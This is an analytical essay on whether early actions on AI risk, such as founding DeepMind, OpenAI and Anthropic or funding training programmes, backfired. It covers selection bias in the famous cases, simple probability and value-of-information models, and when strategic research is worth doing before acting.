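If incentives are the problem, people need commitments they can't rewrite when those become hard to keep, and outsiders who can check on them. The record of such measures is mixed. Hassabis and Suleyman spent years seeking legal independence from Google and failed, because by then Google had no reason to agree. Anthropic has rewritten its own safety policy several times. METR found that one of Anthropic's public reports was too reassuring, but it could check only because Anthropic allowed it to.

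It may be easier to choose carefully whom to empower, since a donor or a talented recruit can say no before there is anything to enforce. But character is hard to judge, even for close colleagues. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Altman in writing that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement and didn't understand what he wanted, yet they worked with him for another six years.

Addressing the unilateralist's curse would take less effort. Before founding a lab, a group could ask the people best placed to start a similar one why they hadn't. Critics such as Ben Hoffman, who objected to the grant to OpenAI in 2017, would have been worth consulting before the decision.

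Advocates of more strategic research can rightly reply that studying incentives is itself strategic research, and such work can be valuable. Anthropic's founders seem to have designed their unusual share structure in response to what went wrong at OpenAI. A study of how mission-driven companies behave once they need billions of dollars might also have helped OpenAI's donors anticipate some of what happened.

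But the reply changes the purpose of the research. A study of incentives will often conclude that founders should make binding commitments early, while they still have little to lose. That conclusion helps only if somebody acts on it. Researchers have incentives too, especially if they hope to work at a lab or have friends at one. Founders could read a study like this and decide that it doesn't apply to them, so the best audience is probably people who stand to gain less from the lab, such as donors, lawmakers and future employees. In 2015, a donor who had read a good study of this kind could have withheld money until the founders' promises were legally binding.

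## How far the famous cases are a fair sample

People who warn about early action on AI risk mostly cite three companies with safety-minded founders: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies are famous because they became powerful, and a company has to become powerful before it can speed up AI much. This selection effect makes the famous cases systematically different from the full set, so they don't by themselves show that anyone who acts early should expect to do harm.

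### Why backfires are easier to remember

Most groups that set out to build AGI never got far. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72 active projects. Eighteen had dedicated work on safety, 12 acknowledged the issue, 4 dismissed it, and 38 had no identifiable stance. DeepMind and OpenAI, which were then collaborating on safety research, are far better known than Big Mother, a British nonprofit, or the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo, both of which at least acknowledged the danger.

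A safety-minded lab that fails does little harm, and people forget it. Nearly all the ones they remember were strong enough to speed up AI, so it can look as if safety-minded labs always speed it up. We can't get the true backfire rate from the survey, though, because a project that works on safety may not have been founded to reduce risk.

Even careful searches miss small projects. An earlier version of the survey found 45 AGI projects in 2017. Three years later, after also searching a database of startups and a site where programmers share code, Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that at least 70 had been active in 2017. The first search had missed more than a third of them, and most of the additions were small.

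Prevented harms are even harder to find. If a talk persuades an engineer not to start an AGI company, there is no company to count. Yudkowsky's reversal in the early 2000s is known mainly because he wrote about it. Successes can also be credited to someone else. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, says that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a training programme for safety researchers. His testimonial is one of several in Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, that Bergal admits are partly cherry-picked.

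Hindsight adds to the distortion by making the outcomes look easy to foresee. The four largest projects in the 2020 survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain research projects in Lausanne. Someone guessing from size which projects would start a race could easily have worried about the Lausanne projects. Ben Hoffman is now remembered for his 2017 warning about a race, but at the time he thought a different harm was more likely.

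### Why some harms go unrecorded

The usual list of backfires may also be too short. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave more than $150 million in 2025 to projects that bring people into AI safety and related fields. In a post, Bergal accepts that such work can misrepresent important ideas, put off people who might have been sympathetic, and empower people who make things worse. Bergal gives Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of a substantial harm, but largely leaves out the arguments that the work has done more harm than good, and invites doubters to discuss them in person.

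That is understandable, since a detailed list of harms might name grantees and colleagues. But as a result, the public record has long accounts of careers that went well and a few sentences about what went wrong. For a similar reason, Wei Dai deleted an example of someone dodging a question about risk. Even the OpenAI founders' emails became public largely because Musk sued.

The data on successes is incomplete too. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people, and 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and that people may have had the funder in mind when they answered. The survey also covered people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would mostly have missed people who heard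 about AGI at a university group and then went to work on making models more capable.

Some harms take years to appear. A reader of Bergal's post cited an analysis in which 49% of MATS alumni were working on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities, or 35 to 1. Someone from MATS then gave a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 8 to 1, based on data that follow alumni over time. The two counts may define the jobs differently, but some people probably also move into capabilities work as they change jobs. The largest possible harm, a catastrophe caused by AI, isn't among the cases because it hasn't happened, and if it does, there may be nobody left to record it.

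### Three backfires in three, or in twenty

A simple calculation shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose that before looking at any cases, every possible backfire rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely (a uniform prior). If *s* of *n* initiatives then turn out to have backfired, the average of the updated beliefs about the rate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who knows of three initiatives, all of which backfired, should estimate the backfire rate at 4/5, or 80%. If they also knew of 17 that didn't backfire, they should estimate it at 4/22, or about 18%.

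The formula assumes that people found the cases without regard to how they turned out. If that is false, even a low rate can look high. Suppose 15% of initiatives backfire, and that people hear about every backfire but only one in twenty of the rest. Then the share of backfires among the cases they hear about is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 78%.

Counting three backfires out of three is also generous, because it is uncertain whether DeepMind and Anthropic backfired at all. The three cases are not independent either, since each later lab was a reaction to an earlier one. If all three count as one event, the estimates fall to 2/3 for one backfire in one case and 2/20, or 10%, for one in 18.

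However, even with a low backfire rate, a few large backfires can outweigh many successes. Suppose 17 of the 20 initiatives each do 1 unit of good and the other three each do 30 units of harm. The total is 17 − 90 = −73, so the movement has done net harm even though 85% of its projects helped. Now suppose one of the 17 did 100 units of good, perhaps by making a treaty possible. The total becomes 16 + 100 − 90 = +26. Changing the value of one project has made the total positive, while the backfire rate is still 15%.

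This seems a fairly realistic picture of AI risk work, in which a few labs had far more effect than most institutes or grants. The average over all 20 is therefore a poor guide to any particular decision. Someone who wants to start a lab should look at what happened to other labs, though there are only a handful of cases. There are many more reading groups to learn from, but anyone who wants to run one should remember that a member might go on to start a lab.

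### What a fair sample would look like

A fair sample would start from a list that someone drew up without looking at outcomes. An initiative could go on the list if it met these conditions:

- It began before the end of 2023, so that its effects have had about three years to appear.
- Its founders or funders said at the time that reducing risk from advanced AI was a main aim.
- In its first three years it had two full-time staff or $100,000 to spend or, if it was a conference, several dozen participants.

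An initiative would stay on the list even if it closed, failed or changed its purpose. The judges would then compare each initiative with what would probably have happened without it.

The details of such a rule matter. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's models, unless building AGI was a stated goal, because there were too many to check one by one. They also excluded Google Brain, which they thought was focused on narrower AI. This was a reasonable way to keep the survey manageable, and they warned that the picture would look very different if deep learning could lead to AGI. But Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, so the survey left out some of the most important work.

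The rule proposed here is awkward too, because it might exclude DeepMind. It isn't clear that reducing risk was one of the company's stated aims in 2010. If it wasn't, the initiative to judge would be the support DeepMind got from people worried about AI risk, and that support had a smaller effect than the company did.

The table applies the rule to ten initiatives. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the two institutes from 2013 and 2014. The ten are examples rather than a random sample, so they are more useful for showing how the judging would work than for estimating the true rate.

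| Initiative | Type | Main evidence | Provisional judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI, 2000 | Institute | Dropped a dangerous plan and warned others, but helped DeepMind find money | Cannot be judged |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2013 | Institute | Produced research whose effect on decisions is hard to trace | Cannot be judged |
| AI Impacts, 2014 | Institute | Same problem | Cannot be judged |
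| Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | Conference | Led to $10 million for safety research, and may have encouraged OpenAI's founders | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Lab | Sped up language models and ended Google's lead | Probably backfired |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Grant | Bought a board seat whose influence didn't last | Probably little effect |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Lab | Very likely sped up AI, but rivals copied its safety policy | Cannot be judged |
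| MATS, 2021 | Training | Far more alumni in safety than in capabilities, by its own count | Probably helped |
| METR, 2022 | Evaluator | Found that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was speeding up | Probably helped |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 | Government body | Tests advanced models, with unclear effects on what companies do | Cannot be judged |

One of the ten cases probably backfired, three probably didn't, and six cannot be judged. The backfire rate is therefore 10% if none of the six backfired and 70% if all of them did. The six may be hard to judge because their good and bad effects are both large, so leaving them out could give a misleading rate. A longer list would probably have a larger share of unclear cases, since most initiatives are less well documented than OpenAI. It would still be worth making, because people could check its individual judgements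 instead of arguing over anecdotes.

### The dispute over the movement's total effect

One reader's comment on Bergal's post in March 2026 is among the clearest arguments about the movement as a whole. The reader suggested that, loosely speaking, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from efforts to build up the field. If so, the reader thought, those efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far, though it wasn't clear that the labs should count.

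Oliver Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. He said the movement has a long public record of worrying about these problems out of altruism, and is one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought this might outweigh the harm from acceleration. But in an earlier statement that Remmelt Ellen quotes in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Habryka said he would feel better about a world without any of the three labs, and that the community seemed to have had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

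Habryka's rule is right if it means judging the movement's harms and benefits against the same imagined world. A critic can't compare the labs with a world in which nobody worried about AI, then compare the safety research with a world in which the same people still did it somewhere else. But the rule doesn't require giving the movement the same share of responsibility for everything. Without the movement, language models might have arrived a year or so later, while research on how to keep a superintelligence under control might hardly exist. The movement could then deserve a small part of the blame for today's AI and most of the credit for today's safety research.

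The benefits of early action are hard to measure. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to excitement about language models, but says the field probably wouldn't have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours isn't neutral on this, since a fifth of the people in Bergal's survey named it as a top influence. *Best practices already exist* credits a decade of such work with producing competent government agencies on AI. It also reports that 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. That rate can't have held for the whole period, because a handful would have become hundreds. The number did rise, but ChatGPT may have caused much of the increase.

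The blogger henryaj argues the opposite in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. The essay compares the people behind human feedback and the scaling laws with virus researchers who were right about the danger of pandemics and may have caused one through their laboratory work. It also argues that American labs may have started the race with China that they said they had to win, citing a Chinese lab's release of an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's at a fraction of the price. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway, which greatly weakens the charge that the movement made things worse.

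A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews, argues that the movement hardly mattered. In the commenter's view, companies would have studied the insides of their models regardless, because customers don't want a black box, and governments worried about deepfakes and jobs might have acted anyway. If so, the main loss was that the money and effort didn't go to malaria nets and better conditions for hens. This argument is a useful check on both sides, since each assumes that the movement had a lot of influence. But it is hard to believe about the labs. Musk funded OpenAI partly out of fear of AI, and he probably wouldn't have done so in 2015 if nobody had warned him.

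The movement's habits of thought are a benefit that is harder to measure. *evalu's shortform*, a forum post, credits Yudkowsky and other early members with tying AI safety to careful reasoning, and argues that without this the movement would have drawn clever people into whatever was popular or pleased their allies. One reply pointed out that subcultures commonly believe such things about themselves, so members should discount the claim. Another answered that most groups with an explicit purpose do advance it, so the starting estimate that this one has should be at least 50%. But many of the labs' critics think the AI-risk movement is one of the exceptions. A third reply raised a harm that few people count. Language models learn from the movement's writing, which often describes humans and AI as enemies, and this may affect how the models see people.

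Every side relies heavily on judgements about what would have happened without the work, which nobody can observe. Schmied's estimate of about a 60% chance that the work has done good so far seems reasonable, but someone could defend 40% on the same evidence.

It may be more useful to ask which kinds of work do harm. Habryka thinks some efforts to build the field are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. He asks whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Bergal also prefers to judge individual projects.

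A common defence of training programmes relies on calculations about typical researchers. These leave out the worst harms people attribute to the movement, which came from a few founders and researchers who were far from typical. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher falls from 10 to 7, so the programme seems to have helped. The person from MATS also guessed that one typical safety researcher makes up for about 100 typical capabilities researchers. On that view, a programme that adds eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher is doing extremely well.

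### Whether earlier AI was worse

The charge against the labs assumes that it was bad for AI to arrive sooner. People who fear AI commonly hold this view, usually because they think safety researchers need time. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, which opposes much of this caution, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI calling work on the frontier of capabilities "highly anti-social".

One reply is that delay has dangers too, because AI might protect people from other disasters, such as the asteroids Altman has mentioned. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact at 0.0001% per century and the risk from building AI too fast at 10%. On those figures, waiting ten years means accepting a 0.00001% risk of extinction by asteroid, so the delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from AI by more than a millionth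 of its size. Alexander notes that the argument is stronger for plagues or nuclear war. But even if those carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, a decade's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to just under 9.9%. Delay would do more serious harm to people who would have lived longer with better medicine, though that harm doesn't make extinction any more likely.

A better reply is that a slower start might not have given people more useful time. Bergal doubts that the labs sped up AI enough to deprive society of many years of preparation, and thinks that without the movement people would be facing the same risks "more blindly". *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* describes an imagined world without it. Nobody warns Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software and leave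 most safeguards to the customer. By the time the companies notice that larger models work much better, chips are cheaper and more plentiful, so they catch up with our world by about 2027 and hand over much of the economy to systems nobody has studied.

An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose that with early labs, AI becomes alarming in year 5 and dangerous in year 12. Without them, it becomes alarming only in year 9, but companies then catch up quickly and it becomes dangerous in year 13. Count each year of preparation after the alarm as 1, and each year before it as *r*, since people prepare less well for something they can't yet see or test:

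- with early labs: 5*r* + 7
- without them: 9*r* + 4

The slower world is better prepared only if *r* is more than 3/4. Paul Christiano's trouble with small models suggests *r* is lower than that for technical research. But if companies don't catch up, and AI becomes dangerous in year 16 instead of year 13, the slower world scores 9*r* + 7 and is better prepared whenever *r* is above zero.

A lot therefore depends on how fast companies would have caught up, which is the least convincing part of the story. Chipmakers expanded partly because ChatGPT increased demand for AI chips. In the story, chips are plentiful without that demand because ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several others during the pandemic. The story includes a disclaimer that it isn't evidence. Without that lucky event, a slower start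 would probably have left the world with fewer chips as well as weaker models, and some of the delay would have lasted.

Bringing AI forward by a year or so probably did less harm than the labs' harshest critics think, and it may even have done some good by alarming people sooner. But this reasoning applies only to the timing, and the early labs also gave the leader close competitors.

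## How much past backfires should raise the value of strategic research

A donor who learns that several early actions on AI risk backfired can turn down the next proposal or study it before funding it. Past backfires are an argument for strategic research only if studying the proposal first is better than both turning it down and funding it immediately.

### What a study is worth

Formally, the value of information is the difference between two averages:

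value of information = E[ max E(outcome | action, finding) ] − max E(outcome | action)

Here E is an average weighted by probability, and max means choosing the action with the best average. The first term applies to someone who chooses after seeing the study's finding, and the second to someone who chooses without it. A free study never has a negative value, because a sensible person can ignore it.

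Suppose an action does 10 units of good if it works and 8 units of harm if it backfires, and that not acting gives 0. If *p* is the chance of a backfire, acting at once is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 10 − 18*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below about 56%. Now suppose researchers can predict whether the action will backfire, and are right 70% of the time whether it is good or bad. Someone who acts only on a favourable prediction gets 70% of the expected good and 30% of the expected harm:

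0.7 × 10(1 − *p*) − 0.3 × 8*p* = 7 − 9.4*p*.

If the chance of a backfire is 40%, acting at once is worth 2.8 and studying first is worth 3.24, so the study adds 0.44. It adds value because an unfavourable prediction would raise the chance of a backfire to about 61%, which is high enough to call the action off. If the chance starts at 20%, the same prediction would raise it only to 37%. Acting would still be the better choice, so the study would add nothing.

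| Chance of a backfire | Act at once | Act only if the study is favourable | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| 56% | about 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 70% | −2.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 80% | −4.4 | −0.52 | 0 |

The study has no value below about 35%, is most valuable near 56%, and has no value again above about 74%. Above that point, the action looks bad even after a favourable prediction, so it is better not to act.

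More backfires therefore don't always make research more valuable. The two estimates that came from counting famous cases, 4/5 and 4/22, fall outside the range where this study has any value. Whatever the study finds, someone who believes 4/5 should stop and someone who believes 4/22 should carry on. More accurate researchers could still help, but only if they were right more than 76% of the time for 4/5 and more than 85% for 4/22.

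Even within the range, a higher backfire rate is mostly a reason to act less. Raising the rate from 20% to 40% lowers the value of acting by 3.6 units and raises the value of the study by only 0.44. Schmied's loosely held estimate for AI safety work as a whole implies a rate of roughly 40%.

Past backfires may matter more for what they show about the size of the harm than about its odds. If a backfire would do 40 units of harm instead of 8, the break-even point falls from 56% to 20%, and the study that was worth nothing at a 20% chance of a backfire is worth 3.2. Someone who used to think a failed project wastes a few million dollars, and now thinks it can speed up a race between companies worth hundreds of billions, has a much better reason to study first than someone who has only become more pessimistic about the odds.

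All these numbers are invented. The 70% is probably the most doubtful, because nobody has shown that researchers can predict that well whether an action will raise or lower AI risk.

### The cost of waiting

The figures so far are for a study that takes no time. If waiting for the study reduces the benefit by 20%, a good action yields 8 instead of 10. At a 40% chance of a backfire, studying first is then worth 2.4, compared with 2.8 for acting at once. Studying first is better only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 10%. A much larger loss is acceptable when the decision is close. At a 56% chance of a backfire, studying first still beats the alternatives unless waiting would reduce the benefit by more than 57%.

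How quickly a benefit shrinks depends on the action, but AI is now changing fast enough for a few months to matter. METR measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to

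2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

or roughly tenfold growth. During a six-month study, they would roughly triple.

The trend in AI time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A tenfold increase is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a tenfold increase over a year wouldn't make a year-old plan ten times as out of date.

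Expert forecasts can become outdated much faster than that. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the January guess no longer looks so bad. A donor who had commissioned a strategy in January would have had reason to rewrite it in March, and perhaps to reverse some of the changes by winter.

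Waiting also gives other people time to act. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* argues that the first people to advise policymakers can disproportionately influence how they see the subject. It is probably better if officials first hear about AI as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage. This is a reasonable argument for talking to officials early, but it needs some care because OpenAI's founders also thought it mattered who was first.

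Fast progress can also make early study more valuable. In an interview listed by Good Ventures' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky says that much of the case for planning depends on the theory that AI could move faster than anyone expects. If it moved slowly, people could work things out as they went. This supports doing the research before a decision comes up, so that nobody has to wait for it, but it gives little support for starting a two-year study of a decision due in March.

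### Whether to leave the research to AI

*Which questions can't we punt* proposes postponing a lot of strategic research because AI may soon be able to do it. The essay's rough guess is that capacity for this research will be 100 times greater in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15 years. The essay recommends focusing for now on questions people have to answer before AI can help, such as which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of the work of government. It would leave questions such as how to divide up distant galaxies until later.

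One commenter calculated how much the prospect of later help from AI should shift people's effort. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, and otherwise no extra work gets done, then studying it now is worth about half as much as it would be without AI. At a 90% chance, it is worth about a tenth as much. But one research topic can easily be more than twice as valuable as another, so some questions that could be postponed would still be worth studying now. The commenter also thought that people could rarely be more than 90% sure of getting the help in time, though the essay's side of the exchange was more confident.

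The latest evidence favours the commenter a little. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strategic research is much more like these tasks than coding is, because there is no quick way to check the answer. But the models are improving fast, so a gap in judgement this year is weak evidence about 2028.

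### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A study has no value if the people making the decision ignore it. Suppose they would act without a study, and would hold back after an unfavourable result only 30% of the time. With a 40% chance of a backfire and no delay, the gain from the study falls from 0.44 to 0.3 × 0.44, or about 0.13. For a founder, 30% might be optimistic, given how strong the incentives at the labs have been.

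The two discounts are worse together than they look separately, because people who wait for a study and then ignore it lose some of the benefit to delay and gain nothing from the study. If waiting reduces the benefit by just 5% and people heed the result 30% of the time, waiting for the study is worth about 2.66, compared with 2.8 for acting at once.

Someone who works at the research institute Forethought shares this worry. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, they write that the work sometimes feels like "writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere", and they worry that the institute is a bit of an echo chamber. Adding researchers improves accuracy less when they share the same assumptions. If three researchers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and at a 40% chance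 of a backfire their combined study is worth 1.21. If they always make the same mistakes, then however many of them there are, their study is worth 0.44, the same as one researcher's.

One partial remedy is to start from the decision the research is meant to inform. In a piece for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman (2023) suggests identifying people who might be open to influence, then working out what they could do, what it would be good for them to do, and what their incentives are. Researchers who start this way are less likely to write an excellent report that no decision-maker needs.

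### The case for more strategic research

In a 2019 article for the research organisation Convergence, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson made one of the fullest arguments for strategic research, which they define as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They argue that people who skip it still have a strategy, but an implicit one that nobody has examined. Their example is the rule that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. This rule fairly describes how some early warnings about AI reached the people who went on to build it.

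They think the value of each kind of research follows an S-shaped curve. Early work is slow because nobody has yet identified the main questions. Then each answer leads to new questions and progress speeds up, until the remaining questions are too hard or depend on facts nobody has. A field should first settle its values, then its strategy, then its tactics, with some work going on at every level. They thought people trying to reduce existential risk agreed well enough on the goal but were still confused about strategy, so an extra researcher would do the most good working on strategy.

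The 2019 paper also explained why Convergence should exist, so its authors had an interest in the conclusion. But it acknowledged that acting on a best guess may be better if human-level AI is coming soon, and that lobbying may be better if enough is already known but few people are willing to act on it. These are the same two discounts, for delay and for being ignored. The paper's view that timing was too uncertain to assume little time was left was reasonable in 2019, but it is harder to defend now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, less than a year away.

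A stronger reason for study is that a single overlooked point can reverse a whole plan. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls a point that would require a major change of direction a crucial consideration. He compares discovering one to a hiker who has been carefully fine-tuning a route and then notices that the compass needle has come loose. One example is Yudkowsky's discovery that a superintelligence might not be good. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom wrote that for many important parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

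But crucial considerations can come in long sequences, each reversing the one before. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. Yes, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
2. No, because people could use it to make terrible weapons.
3. Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
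5. Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer.

He adds two more steps and says there is no clear reason to think the sequence ends there. He also points out that people could use the same template for other technologies. Ten months after the talk, Altman emailed Musk an argument that closely resembles the third step. A little more study might have taken OpenAI's founders to the fourth step, and a little more to the fifth, which would have favored going ahead after all. So one would have to show both that the founders missed an important consideration and that, with more study, they would have stopped at the right one.

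### What the research has changed

Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, gives a discouraging account of strategic research, though he badly wanted it to succeed. He led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance but couldn't spend the money as fast as he wanted, partly because nobody knew which goals were worth funding. He had discussed this for hundreds of hours with other experienced people, but they agreed on very little. They disagreed even about whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, perhaps partly because the field now had more veterans, and so more views.

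Muehlhauser and others had tried to clear this up through research, but he thought they had added only a little clarity. The work he found most informative was mostly factual. It included forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive, OpenAI's measurements of how models improve with size, and a Washington research centre's studies of which countries and companies make advanced chips. This suggests that strategists often learn more from good factual studies than from more essays on strategy. Such research is also hard to share with only the right people. OpenAI's scaling results, for example, encouraged its competitors too.

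The research had some practical effects. Muehlhauser writes that Open Philanthropy came to think a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, including particular lines of alignment research, and funded them. Where it was still unsure, it paid for training and careers that would be useful under many strategies. The biggest success came early. Rozendal and colleagues credit earlier research with the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might threaten human survival, which redirected a great deal of money and effort.

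One reader of the Convergence article predicted this pattern. He thought researchers had already found nearly all the crucial considerations they could reliably find with such methods, and said that valuable results within a few years could prove him wrong. Muehlhauser's account, two years later, mostly supports him. So does *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, a 2022 series that sets out 15 rival perspectives and says the field still "lacks strategic clarity".

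More recent evidence points the other way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that, because of METR's study of Anthropic, he now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and is moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. A few months of careful measurement changed an expert's view on a question that people had argued about for years. Its value in the formal sense depends on what Davidson and others now do differently.

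### How strategic research can backfire

Writing about strategy can also make things worse. *Superintelligence* was a careful book, yet it was one of the influences on OpenAI's founders. Rozendal and colleagues warn that a study of possible catastrophes may give ideas to careless or malicious people, and that opponents can more easily frustrate a plan once it is published. Poor research can also make good research harder to find.

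Their most worrying example is research that overstates how uncertain everything is, which would make careful people hold back while careless ones took the lead. The 30% in the model doesn't account for this problem, because it treats everyone as equally likely to listen. A correct warning against building AI could increase the risk if it persuades only the people who would have built it most carefully. Some people at the labs would give this as a reason not to follow such advice. They may sometimes be right, but believing it also suits their interests.

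In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Wei Dai lists the risks of his own writing. He might be wrong or overconfident, readers might take a good idea too far, or an idea might do more to help people build AI than to help them make it safe. He tries to deal with these risks by stating his uncertainty, arguing with overenthusiastic readers and sometimes keeping quiet. He has no answer to the risk that he might be the first to discuss an idea and then fail to develop it, while someone who would have pursued it harder leaves it alone.

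Rozendal and colleagues still think strategic research is less likely than action to do direct harm, because there is more time to correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. That seems right for most reports, though it is less true of a bestseller that reaches billionaires.

### When study can't settle the sign

Some effects may be too uncertain for any feasible study to resolve. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about the consequences of our actions. In the first kind, we have no particular reason to expect the unknown effects to be bad rather than good, so it seems fine to ignore them. For example, helping a stranger across the road might change who is born centuries from now. In the second kind, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, but no good way to weigh them.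 Founding a safety-minded AI lab is plausibly an example of complex cluelessness.

Anthony DiGiovanni made a related point in a discussion under Schmied's list of possible harms. He argued that the effects we can think of are a tiny, biased sample of all the effects that matter, so even if they look good on balance, it is dubious to assume that the rest will too. Schmied was sympathetic to extrapolating from known effects and thought DiGiovanni underestimated how much we know, but had no quick rebuttal.

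If DiGiovanni is right, it may be a mistake to give the chance of a backfire as a single number. Suppose someone can only narrow it down to between 30% and 80%. After a favourable study the range becomes about 16% to 63%, and after an unfavourable one it becomes 50% to 90%. Both ranges include the break-even point of 56%, so the person still can't say whether to act.

Karnofsky raised a less technical version of this worry in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. After the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people could now be 60% sure that a well-defined safety project would help, Karnofsky said that the odds are worse than 51 to 49 and get closer to even as one learns more. He gave alignment research as an example, since a promising method might draw people away from another that would have worked.

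A study is worth most when the decision is close, provided the researchers are accurate enough. With a 49% chance of a backfire, the study in the model is worth 1.21, nearly three times what it is worth at 40%, but this assumes that the researchers are right 70% of the time. With a 49% chance of a backfire, they have to be right more than about 57% of the time for the study to be worth anything. They may not manage that if learning about more considerations mainly uncovers equally strong points on the other side.

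It is also odd to expect research to pull one's estimate towards even, because anyone who can predict that a study will make them less confident should be less confident already. Karnofsky seems to accept this, which is presumably why his odds are so close to even before he does the research. Further study could then move him either way, and he has no general reason to expect it to be useless.

He was also talking about effects on billions of years of history. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was realistic for some projects if they are judged only by how they will look in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky largely agreed that narrower aims allow more confidence. Most arguments about the labs are of this narrower kind. Someone can study whether a new lab would make OpenAI cut its testing without knowing what the universe should look like in a billion years.

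Extreme cluelessness doesn't support strategic research on AI any more than it supports action. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that if we are ignorant enough about whether the long-term future is good or bad overall, reducing existential risk becomes less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Donors who believed that would fund those charities instead of AI strategy research. But people also have reason to prevent a catastrophe because it would kill them and everyone they know, and that reason doesn't depend on the value of the far future.

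A donor who turns down a safety project also affects the future in ways that nobody can trace. The model sets the value of doing nothing at 0 only for convenience.

### Which decisions deserve a study

Studying an action first is most valuable when a lot is at stake. If the good and the harm in the model were both 100 times larger, the study would be worth 44 instead of 0.44, and it might take no more work. A foundation can sensibly spend months studying a $30 million grant to an AI lab, but spending that long on a grant to a university reading group would mostly waste the organisers' time.

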